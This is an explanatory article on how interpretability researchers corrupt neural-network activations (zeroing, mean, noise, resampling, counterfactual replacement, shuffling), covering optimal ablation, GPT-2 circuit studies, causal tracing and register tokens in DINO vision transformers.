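# Corrupting internal activations by zeroing, noise, replacement and shuffling: what each test shows about a neural network

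## What does it mean to corrupt an activation, and what are the options?

An activation is the vector of numbers that part of a neural network produces while processing an input. Corrupting an activation means overwriting or disturbing that vector partway through the computation. The rest of the network then runs on the altered vector, and researchers measure how much the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, do this to find out which parts a network depends on for a given behaviour. They call it ablation, knockout, activation patching or causal intervention, and usage varies by author.

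Corrupting an activation means replacing it with something else: zeros, an average, random noise, or a value recorded on another input. The experimenter has to choose a replacement because a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has no null value for a component's output (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026). The choice can reverse a test's conclusion. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) studied the register tokens of image models, which are extra vectors that serve as working space and are tied to no part of the picture. Accuracy fell steeply when they zeroed these vectors, but barely fell when they used any of three other replacements.

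Probing here means testing by intervention, though the word often refers to training a small classifier on activations to see whether it can recover some property of the input. If the classifier succeeds, the activation contains that information, but only an intervention shows whether later layers use it. Parodi and colleagues could decode an image's class from single registers, yet the models did not appear to need that information for the tasks in the study.

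### The forward pass of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run from those tokens to a prediction of the next one. At every token position the model maintains a vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 this vector starts as the sum of a token embedding, which encodes the word, and a position embedding, which encodes where the word stands. Each layer then adds to it twice:

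stream after attention = stream + sum of the attention heads' outputs

stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP block

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of the residual stream as a shared channel. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a component in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 9.

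Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over positions, which sum to one, and outputs a weighted average of vectors derived from the streams at those positions. The weights depend on how well a "query" vector at the receiving position matches a "key" vector at each source position. In a language model, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, and the model predicts the next token from there. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small network that processes each position separately.

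Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each head and each MLP block. In the simplified form that Li and Janson (2024) give in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, it divides the vector by its own length. A replacement value is added to the other contributions in the stream, so if it is ten times as long as the original, normalisation shrinks all the others, including those the experimenter meant to leave alone.

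After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of the experiments use, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components to corrupt.

### The intervention and the metric

Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and A(x) the value of some component A on that input. A can be a single neuron, a direction in the residual stream, an attention head, an MLP block or an entire layer. In Li and Janson's definition, the intervention computes everything before A as usual, sets A to a chosen value a, then computes every later component from its inputs, some of which have changed. The result is written M(x; A ← a). Setting a = A(x) gives back the ordinary output. A narrower version changes only one connection,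 so that one later component receives a while all the others still receive A(x).

The effect of the corruption is the change in a metric P, averaged over inputs:

effect = P(M(x; A ← a)) − P(M(x))

Three metrics recur:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the top-ranked token is the correct one.
- Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.
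- KL divergence is the sum over tokens y of p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the original output distribution and q the corrupted one.

Accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence can give conflicting results for the same run. Accuracy stays the same until the top answer changes, even if that answer's lead has shrunk. Logit difference registers gradual change and cancels out anything that raises both candidates equally, which is why the forum version of *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends it over the others when metrics conflict. KL divergence compares the whole output and counts any departure from the original as damage. Li and Janson prefer it partly because some components normally lower the score on a task, and a metric that rewarded correct answers would count removing them as an improvement.

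Several experiments use the indirect object identification task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Each prompt contains two names and repeats one of them, and the right continuation is the name that occurs once. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to ..." should continue with "John". The model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3 percent of such prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a small set of components claimed to carry out one behaviour.

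### What to overwrite, and in which run

A remove-one test corrupts a component, or a whole circuit, and leaves the rest of the network intact. If performance collapses, the corrupted part was necessary under that corruption. Removing any large set of components does some harm, so large removals need a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares accuracy after removing a circuit with accuracy after removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

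A keep-only test corrupts everything outside the circuit to check whether the circuit is sufficient on its own. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write it as M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside the circuit, with ã as the replacement, and report the share of the full model's logit difference that remains. The two tests depend on the replacement value to very different degrees. The indirect object circuit covers 1.1 percent of all combinations of head and token position, so a keep-only test at that level of detail overwrites the other 98.9 percent, and the circuit's heads take much of their input from the replacement values.

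Both tests damage a clean run, but experimenters can also repair a damaged one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", and repeat that second run with one component, A, set to its stored value from the first. This is written M(x*; A ← A(x)), where x is the clean prompt and x* the corrupted one. If the answer "Paris" comes back, the component's clean value was enough to restore it. Many papers call damaging a clean run "noising" and restoring clean values "denoising", even when no random noise is involved.

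*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy circuit to show that corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run can give different results. If the right answer requires both components A and B, corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer, but restoring only A in a corrupted run doesn't repair it, because B is still wrong. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, but corrupting one has no visible effect. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the name to the output only when the usual heads are disabled.

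Restoration can also hide the importance of earlier components, because an activation late in the network already contains the results of the clean computation before it. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a neuron completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using information from an earlier attention head. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, so the head looks unimportant, even though the neuron could not have reached its clean value without the head.

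### The corruptions

Li and Janson distinguish total ablation, where the replacement is statistically independent of the input x, from partial ablation, where it may still depend on x. In the formulas below, X′ is another input drawn from a reference dataset, and μ is the average of A(X′) over that dataset.

**Zero ablation** sets a = 0. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the activation into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input, A(x) = μ + δ(x). Zeroing removes both terms. Later layers may rely on μ as a constant offset, so removing it can do harm unrelated to the input.

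**Mean ablation** sets a = μ and removes only δ(x). How close this comes to zeroing depends on the size of μ. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five model families whose average activations lie near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero.

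The reference dataset also determines what replacing an activation with its mean removes, because the mean keeps only what is constant across that dataset. In the task Wang and colleagues studied, every prompt contains two names, one of them repeated. They took their means over prompts with three unrelated names instead. If they had averaged over the task's own prompts, μ would still have carried the information that a name was repeated, which would have kept helping the model.

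**Additive noise** sets a = A(x) + ε, where each coordinate of ε is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is a partial ablation because the original activation is still part of the sum, and σ determines how much of it later layers can recover. Zhang and Nanda describe a common method that adds the noise to the embeddings of the key words in a prompt, with σ set to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

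**Noise replacement** discards the original activation. One version sets a = μ + s·ε, where s holds the standard deviation of each coordinate, ε is now standard Gaussian noise, and the product is taken coordinate by coordinate. Another version keeps only the original's length and picks a random direction, setting a = ‖A(x)‖ · ε/‖ε‖.

**Random replacement** sets a = A(X′), a real activation from an unrelated input. Papers often call it resample ablation. Implementations treat position differently. Li and Janson copy activations position by position, padding the other input on the left if it is too short. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws a single vector from a pool that mixes all prompts and positions, and uses the same draw in every run it compares so that the draw can't cause differences between them.

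**Counterfactual replacement** sets a = A(π(x)), where π(x) is a paired input that differs from x only in the detail under study. The choice of pair determines what the test can detect. In the Mary and John prompt, changing "Mary gave" to "John gave" changes both the right answer and its position among the two opening names. Also swapping the opening names changes the answer but keeps its position the same. Replacing the activation of a component that encodes only position should therefore have an effect with the first pair but not with the second. The method needs pairs that line up token by token, and for some tasks nobody can construct them.

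**Position shuffling** replaces A(x, j), the component's value at position j on input x, with A(x, τ(j)), where τ is a random permutation of the positions. This keeps every vector from the input but changes their order. If the later computation ignores order, the shuffle cannot change the output, whatever the vectors contain.

"Shuffling" can also refer to a different operation. Parodi and colleagues permuted registers across the images in a batch, separately at each layer. The network then processes each image with registers from other images, so this is random replacement. It removes the input's own information and leaves the layout unchanged.

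Random draws are similarly ambiguous, because an experimenter can draw a whole vector at once or each coordinate separately. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses both methods. Its resampling writes in one complete recorded vector, and its Gaussian replacement draws each coordinate separately from a distribution with that coordinate's mean and standard deviation. Separate draws can combine values that never occur together in a real activation. This can happen even with recorded values if they come from different inputs.

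The average squared length of an activation equals ‖μ‖² plus the sum of the variances of its coordinates. The mean alone is therefore too short, while noise with matched means and variances has the right squared length on average. Additive noise raises the average squared length by σ² per coordinate.

Compared over many inputs, the corruptions preserve these properties of normal activations:

| Corruption | Typical length | Mean | Variance | Correlations between coordinates | Real activation | Information about this input | Order of positions |
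|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | no | no | no | no | no | none | no |
| Mean ablation | no, too short | yes | no | no | no | none | only if averaged per position |
| Additive noise | no, too long | yes | too large | weakened | no | yes, blurred | yes, blurred |
| Noise replacement, matched mean and variance, separate coordinates | yes, on average | yes | yes | no | no | none | only if matched per position |
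| Noise replacement, matched length only | yes | no | no | no | no | only the length | no |
| Random replacement, whole vector | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | none | yes, if copied position by position |
| Counterfactual replacement | yes | nearly | nearly | nearly | yes | all but the detail under study | yes |
| Position shuffling | yes | yes, across positions | yes, across positions | yes | yes, but misplaced | yes, except location | no |

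*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeros and noise can push a model off-distribution, producing activations unlike those the later layers received during training. Using real activations from another input reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so a value from another input, even if ordinary on its own, creates a combination that would almost never occur normally. The measured damage can therefore come from deletion, the loss of information about the input, or from spoofing, the false or incoherent information that the replacement adds.

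## Why does the measured damage mix lost information with false information?

Overwriting an activation causes deletion and spoofing together, because it removes one value and inserts another. The resulting drop in accuracy or rise in KL divergence is a single number, so it doesn't show which of the two caused the harm. Li and Janson propose a replacement that minimizes spoofing.

Deletion does harm only if later layers depend on the activation's information about the input x. Spoofing takes two forms. The replacement may indicate a different input x′, so later layers compute roughly what they would have computed for x′. Or it may contradict the information about x in the untouched components, so later activations take values that never occurred in training and that the network never learned to turn into sensible outputs.

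Li and Janson illustrate the difference between lost and false information with a classifier that has only two inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. With A intact, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 1. If A's information were removed and the classifier gave each label a probability of 0.5, the log loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead writes A's value from x′ into the run on x, the run contains just as little information about x, but the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

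### Two networks that zeroing cannot tell apart

Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (h1, h2) = (10, s), where s is +1 or −1 at random. Two networks use this component differently, but each network's answer is the sign of its final score.

- Network A gets the right answer u, also +1 or −1, from another path. Its score is u · h1/10.
- Network B has to output s. Its score is h1 · h2/10.

A needs h1 to be positive and makes no use of h2. B needs the particular value that h2 takes on this input. If a score of exactly zero counts as a coin flip, the corruptions give these accuracies:

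| Replacement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 100% | 50% |
| Random replacement | 100% | 50% |
| Additive noise, standard deviation 1 on both coordinates | about 100% | 84% |
| Additive noise, standard deviation 10 on both coordinates | 84% | 53% |

Zeroing sets both scores to zero, so the two networks look equally dependent on the component. Replacing the activation with its mean, (10, 0), leaves A's score unchanged and sets B's to zero. Random replacement inserts (10, s′), where s′ is newly drawn. A is unaffected, but B outputs s′ and is right half the time.

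Additive noise gives a less clear result. With a standard deviation of 1, h1 practically never changes sign, and h2 keeps the sign of s with probability 0.84. With a standard deviation of 10, h1 turns negative in 16 percent of runs, which lowers A's accuracy by 16 points even though A never needed the information in h1. B then has the right sign when both coordinates keep their signs or both flip, which happens with probability 0.841 × 0.540 + 0.159 × 0.460 = 0.527.

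The example also shows that spoofing differs from being off-distribution. Setting h2 to 1,000 in network A would put it far outside the range the network received in training, but would do no harm. Random replacement in network B writes in an ordinary value, which produces the wrong answer half the time. Li and Janson make the same two points in general terms. They note that an off-distribution value is harmless if later layers compute the same thing from it, and that an ordinary value can still point to the wrong input.

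Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later made a similar distinction in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They showed that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution, and they divided these departures into harmless and pernicious ones. A departure v is harmless if the later computation ψ gives ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for the activations h under study. It is pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't use on natural inputs, or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't detect. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer that a researcher wants to describe.

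### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed on a task without component A. They measure performance against the full model's own outputs and change only A, using a replacement that contains no information about the input x. They choose the replacement that does the least harm, because if two replacements both remove all the information and one does more harm, the lost information can't explain the extra harm.

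Write R for the replacement, which may be random, and L for the loss. The damage, which they call the ablation loss gap, is

Δ(R) = E[ L( M(X; A ← R), M(X) ) ]

where the average runs over inputs X from the task and over any randomness in R. For language models L is KL divergence, which is zero for the intact model. In a total ablation R is independent of X, as with zeros, the mean or an activation from an unrelated input. Counterfactual replacement is only partial, and so is noise scaled to the length of the original activation, since the length depends on the input.

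Optimal ablation replaces A(x) with the constant a* that minimises the expected loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a), where g(a) = E[ L( M(X; A ← a), M(X) ) ]

No total ablation can do less damage than a*. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any total ablation with replacement R. Average over inputs first, with R held fixed, and then over R: Δ(R) = E_R[ E_X[ L( M(X; A ← R), M(X) ) | R ] ]. This is the law of total expectation.
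2. Because R is independent of X, knowing that R = r doesn't change which inputs are likely. The inner average is therefore the damage done by the constant r, which is g(r).
3. By the definition of a*, g(r) ≥ g(a*) for every r.
4. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) is itself at least g(a*). So Δ(R) = E_R[g(R)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ(a*).

This argument requires R to be independent of X. If R depends on X, as in a partial ablation, then fixing R also narrows down the input, and the inner average is no longer g(r). For example, additive noise of standard deviation 1 leaves network B at 84 percent, although no constant gets B above 50 percent.

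The proof gives a way to measure spoofing. Every total ablation R removes all the information that A carried about the input, and so does a*. The excess Δ(R) − Δ(a*) can therefore only come from the values that R puts in.

In Network B, log loss separates the two kinds of damage. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the network's score to a probability for +1, and the log loss is computed against the true s. The clean loss is log(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.313. Under mean replacement the score is 0 and the loss is log 2 = 0.693. No other constant does better, because moving the score away from zero raises the loss when the sign is wrong by more than it lowers the loss when the sign is right. Random replacement gives the right sign half the time, for an average loss of (0.313 + 1.313)/2 = 0.813. The increase of 0.12 over mean replacement is spoofing. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it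 is 50 percent under both replacements.

The same arithmetic shows why zeroing can't distinguish A from B. If A's score also goes through a sigmoid, zeroing produces a KL divergence of 0.111 from the intact output in both networks. In A, the whole divergence is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, since using the constant (10, 0) instead reduces it to zero. No constant gives B a lower divergence than zero does, so none of B's divergence is excess.

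This definition relies on measuring the loss against the model's own outputs. If the loss compared A with the correct labels instead, raising h1 would always make A more confident in a right answer, so the best constant would be infinitely large.

The mean is the optimal constant in the special case where the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear in the activation, with coefficients independent of it. Li and Janson point out that the mean can be arbitrarily bad outside that case. There is no formula for the optimal constant, a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The result only approximates a*, so the measured gap may be larger than the true minimum but never smaller.

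### Single components in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared six replacements on the indirect object task, applying each separately to each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. For the optimised replacement, they trained a separate constant for each token position, with a shared one for the late positions that only some prompts reach. When using zeros or trained constants, they did not replace the activation at the initial padding token, because it is the same for every prompt. For counterfactual replacement, they took activations from a run of the same sentence with other, randomly chosen names.

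| Replacement | Average gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random replacement | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual replacement | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

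For the median component, spoofing accounts for about 89 percent of the damage from zeroing, 67 percent from mean replacement and 82 percent from random replacement. These are minimum figures, because the optimal constant may also cause some spoofing.

The last column suggests that spoofing inflates some components' gaps more than others, which changes their ranking, so most users can't ignore the problem. Li and Janson treat counterfactual replacement as the best earlier estimate of deletion, since changing only the names creates little conflict with the rest of the network's activations. The optimal constant orders the components much as counterfactual replacement does, while zeroing often orders them differently. However, counterfactual replacement is a partial ablation, not ground truth. Its average gap is more than eight times the optimal one, even though the two are close for the median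 component. A minority of components with very large counterfactual gaps would produce that pattern.

On the same task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests how well ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone identifies the known backup heads of GPT-2 small. It reports an AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, of 0.603 for zeroing, 0.691 for random replacement, 0.699 for Gaussian replacement and 0.753 for the mean, so zeroing again comes last. The paper's own method, which also measures a head's effect with other heads disabled, reaches between 0.941 and 0.974 whatever the replacement. A backup head does little while the usual heads work, so removing it alone deletes little, whatever constant replaces it.

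### Circuits

The keep-only test replaces most of the network at once, which creates more opportunities for spoofing. Li and Janson define a circuit as a set of connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections, and they use gradient descent to search for small sets that reproduce the full model's output. For optimal ablation, they train the replacement constants during the same search. Each component gets one constant for all token positions, which puts optimal ablation at a disadvantage compared with replacements that vary by position.

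At 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, the best circuit under optimal constants had a KL divergence 32 percent lower than the best under counterfactual replacement, 62 percent lower than the best under the mean, and 88 percent lower than the best under random replacement. Circuits that researchers had worked out by hand also scored far better under optimal constants. At equal size, the search improved on the hand-made indirect object circuit by only 29 percent under optimal constants. Under the other three replacements, it found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 percent less divergence than the hand-made one.

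The researchers who built the circuits by hand chose components by studying what each one does. Li and Janson therefore argue that these circuits probably contain the important parts, and that their poor scores under other replacements come largely from spoofing. This argument is plausible, but it isn't independent proof because it assumes the hand-made circuits are roughly right.

A comparison of two tasks also supports the argument. In the Greater-Than task of Hanna and colleagues (2023), a model has to continue prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a two-digit number above 12. These prompts share one template, so a randomly drawn prompt differs only in the noun and the years. The indirect object prompts have several templates, so a random draw can put a different word at nearly every position. Under random replacement, the best circuits that Li and Janson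 compared had a divergence of 0.056 on Greater-Than and 1.779 on the indirect object task. With optimal constants, the figures were 0.029 and 0.176, a much smaller difference. One would expect mismatched words at irrelevant positions to cause contradictions between the replaced and the retained activations.

Trained constants might act like fine-tuning and produce the right answers from unrelated components. Li and Janson tested this with random circuits of 400 to 500 connections on the indirect object task. The random circuits' average divergence was 2.723 with optimal constants and 4.529 with the mean, while the circuit found by the search scored 0.176. For this comparison, they trained the constants for 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000 because longer training had done little for random circuits in a smaller sample.

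### Factual recall

Li and Janson also applied the constant to causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues (2022) for locating where a model retrieves a fact. The experimenter corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns when one part of the network is restored:

recovered share = 1 − E[max(0, p_clean − p_restored)] / (E[p_clean] − E[p_corrupted])

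Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject by adding noise to its token embeddings. Li and Janson instead replaced those embeddings with a trained constant, and compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL using prompts held out from training. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6 percent. Noise lowered this to 12.3 percent and the constant to 8.7 percent. The smaller drop under noise is consistent with noise being a partial ablation, which leaves some information about the subject in place.

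The two corruptions also gave different locations for the fact. Restoring the attention output of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability under the constant, while no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 percent under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 percent under the constant and 7.0 percent under noise. Recovery was concentrated in a few places under the constant, while noise produced a little recovery over most of the network. Li and Janson trained the constant to minimise the numerator of the formula, which partly explains the high peaks, but it is harder to attribute the low values elsewhere to that training.

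The results with the constant weaken Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the last token of the subject is a special site for MLP processing. Under noise, restoring five MLP layers at that token alone recovered 19.3 percent, more than half of the 33.8 percent recovered by restoring them at every subject token. Under the constant, the figures were 11.1 and 35.2 percent, so the earlier subject tokens play a larger part.

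### Limits of optimal ablation

The constant has to be trained, and its best value depends on what else the experimenter removes. A search that tries thousands of candidate circuits can't retrain the constants for each one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found optimal ablation too slow to run on their larger models. On the smaller ones, they trained the constants separately from the circuit search, which takes less computation than the procedure Li and Janson prefer.

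In that form the constants had little advantage over the mean. Mueller and colleagues score circuits by their distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with optimal constants scored 0.30, those found with means 0.29, and those found with counterfactual replacement 0.03. The scoring also used counterfactual replacement, so it favoured circuits found the same way. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the scoring has no such bias, the three methods had similar AUROCs of 0.77 for optimal constants, 0.78 for means and 0.73 for counterfactual replacement. The benchmark doesn't test Li and Janson's claim about the size of the damage, but its results don't suggest that separately trained constants find better circuits than means do.

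The best constant also depends on the task distribution. If s were +1 on 90 percent of inputs, the best constant for network B would favour +1, and B would get 90 percent of the answers right. The component would then look less important, even though B used it as before. The gap under optimal ablation therefore measures a component's importance on a particular set of prompts.

Some spoofing can remain even with the best constant. Suppose the experimenter replaces only h2, leaving h1 at 10, and a later layer in B rounds h2 to whichever of +1 and −1 is nearer. The rounding turns every constant into one of the two answers, so no constant can represent uncertainty, and the lowest achievable log loss is 0.813 instead of 0.693. Li and Janson acknowledge this problem for components that normally carry strong and exact information. One remedy is to train the network with dropout, which randomly zeroes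 activations during training so that zero comes to mean "no information". But that produces a different network, and dropout encourages it to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to interpret.

Finally, the optimiser may settle on a value that the component never produces. Li and Janson concede that such a constant could activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms.

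Liu and Chen (2026) give a reason for more caution in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models, then trained interventions to switch the model's answer. On a pronoun task, where the pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons, more than half of the effect came from the planted pathways in 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions. The activations in these interventions were no further from natural ones than the rest, by the usual nearest-neighbour measure. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied on neurons outside their normal range, though that check can miss unusual combinations of normal values. Liu and Chen optimised swaps between inputs, whereas a constant has less freedom to exploit a hidden pathway because it has to work for every input at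 once.

Simpler replacements remain common. Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value for the model, but they use it in their main experiments and repeat those with the mean. *Thinking Sparks!* argues for zeroing because, in a pilot on a small reasoning model, replacing heads with their means barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large drop under zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. Such a drop can imply very little, since zeroing the component in Network A reduces performance to chance even though the component carries no information about the answer.

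## Why can zeroing break a model that does not need what was zeroed?

Zeroing breaks Network A because the network needs the component's constant output, though it doesn't need the component's information about the input. Network A is invented, but Parodi and colleagues found that the register tokens of real image models behave in much the same way.

### Registers and the [CLS] token

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches and keeps one vector for each patch, as a language model does for each token of text. It also has a [CLS] token, a learned vector with no location in the image, which gathers information about the whole image. Every position can receive information from every other position.

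Large vision transformers often store global information in uninformative patches, such as plain background. The vectors at those patches become unusually long and stop describing their own part of the image, which harms tasks that depend on local detail. To address this, Darcet and colleagues (2024) added a few empty tokens, called registers, to the model's input. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) explains that registers give the model a place for internal computation without changing the patch vectors. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that even untrained registers prevent the long vectors, which suggested that a register's exact content might not matter.

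Parodi and colleagues tested this idea on DINOv2 and DINOv3, each with four trained registers, and on a version of DINOv2 without registers for comparison. Each model came in two sizes, with about 21 million and 86 million parameters, and had 12 blocks, each consisting of attention and an MLP. The researchers kept the weights fixed and evaluated the vectors that came out of the last block.

### Overwriting the registers after every block

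Parodi and colleagues overwrote the registers after every block, because if they had done so only once, the next block could have refilled them with information from the patches. A register can still collect information about the image during a block, but overwriting discards it before the next block begins.

They compared four replacements:

- zeros
- the mean register activation at that layer, taken over 5,000 images
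- Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance in each coordinate as the registers at that layer
- registers from other images in the same batch, with a new random assignment at each layer

For classification, a linear classifier chose among 1,000 classes from the [CLS] vector. The correspondence task used the patch vectors to match points between two altered views of the same image. For segmentation, a linear classifier assigned each patch to one of 21 categories. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the categories. No task used the registers directly, so they could affect the scores only through the [CLS] and patch vectors.

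The table gives the results for the smaller models. Scores are percentages, and the last two rows compare the final patch vectors with those of a normal run.

| Measure | Model | Intact registers | Zeros | Mean | Matched noise | Other images' registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | DINOv2 | 67.3 | 48.4 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| Classification | DINOv3 | 62.0 | 25.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
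| Correspondence | DINOv2 | 69.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| Correspondence | DINOv3 | 78.9 | 57.8 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Segmentation | DINOv2 | 71.3 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| Segmentation | DINOv3 | 78.5 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Cosine similarity of patches | DINOv2 | 1 | 0.605 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| Cosine similarity of patches | DINOv3 | 1 | 0.584 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

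Zeroing cut DINOv3's classification accuracy by more than half and its segmentation score by over a third. None of the other replacements changed any score by more than 0.6 points. In the larger models, zeroing lowered classification accuracy by 19.3 and 36.5 points, while the other replacements changed no score by more than 0.8 points.

Registers from other images are the strictest test of the three harmless replacements, because they contain real information about the wrong picture. If later blocks used registers to identify what was in the image, this replacement should have reduced performance. It didn't, so these tasks don't appear to require the values that the registers take on a particular image.

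Even zeroing the registers left much of the information about the image in place. DINOv2 lost only 0.6 points on a retrieval task that used the model's vectors to match two altered views of the same picture among 2,000.

### How a zeroed register does harm

A register set to zero still takes part in attention. The next block computes a key for it, and every other position gives it some weight. Layer normalisation can't rescale a vector of zeros to normal length, so it outputs only its fixed, learned offset, which the block uses in place of the usual register.

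A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. In the last layer of DINOv3, the [CLS] token gives 29.1 percent of its attention to the four registers. Suppose each of the 196 patches has an attention score of 0 and each register a score of 3. Leaving out the [CLS] token's attention to itself, the registers' share is

4e³ / (4e³ + 196) = 29.1 percent.

If zeroing lowers the registers' scores to 0, their share of [CLS]'s attention falls to 4/200, or 2 percent. Attention weights must add up to one, so the patches' share rises from 71 to 98 percent, and [CLS] receives about 38 percent more from them. The next block starts from an abnormal [CLS] vector. Replacing each register with its mean keeps its key roughly the same, so the shares hardly change.

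The measured attention patterns fit this account. Parodi and colleagues compared the normal and altered patterns using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint and is zero when the two are identical. At the last layer of DINOv3, the divergence was 0.18 with zeroed registers and 0.001 with mean registers. In DINOv2 it was 0.144 and 0.005. The divergence started at zero in the first layer and grew from layer to layer, as expected if each block passed a distorted input to the next.

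Zeroing individual registers also gave misleading evidence of specialisation. In each of the two smaller models, the register with the most decodable information about the image's class was also the one whose zeroing disturbed attention most. In DINOv3, zeroing that register produced a divergence of 0.076, compared with 0.006 to 0.022 for the others. But the model performed just as well when all four registers were replaced with registers from other images, so neither the decoding nor the zeroing result showed that it needed the class information in that register.

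### Were the replacements a fair test?

The replacements that did not hurt DINOv2's scores still changed its internal computation. According to the cosine similarities in the table, they turned the final patch vectors by about 16 to 18 degrees on average, while zeroing turned them by more than 50 degrees.

The evidence from DINOv3 is weaker on this point because the harmless replacements rotated its patch vectors by less than 4 degrees. Its registers may be nearly the same for every image, so swapping them between images would test very little. Later blocks may also be unaffected by how the registers differ between images. Neither possibility suggests that the model needs image-specific registers, but DINOv2 is a better test of whether a model can work without them.

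To check whether zeros are harmful wherever they are placed, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random patches instead of the four registers. The smaller models lost at most 1 point of classification accuracy and the larger ones at most 2.3. This rules out a general weakness to zeros, but zeroing four patches is a much smaller intervention than zeroing four registers. Four patches are only 2 percent of the patches in DINOv3, while the registers receive 29.1 percent of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer.

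If replacing a component with its mean never did any harm, the good results for registers would be meaningless. As a last check, Parodi and colleagues therefore replaced the [CLS] token with its mean, and classification accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Mean replacement can therefore reveal when a model depends on a component's content. However, this was an easy case. The classifier works from the [CLS] vector, so the replacement gave it the same input for every image and it could not beat chance. A component that affects the classifier only indirectly, as the registers do, would have made a more informative comparison.

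### What the register experiment leaves open

All the harmless replacements keep the registers' usual mean, either exactly or on average. Zeroing is the only one that removes it and the only one that does damage. The results therefore don't show whether the models need something close to this mean or would accept any vector of ordinary length. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the models need "plausible register-like activations", but they didn't test noise of the same length in a random direction, or noise stronger than the registers' natural variation. We therefore don't know how far a register can depart from normal before performance suffers.

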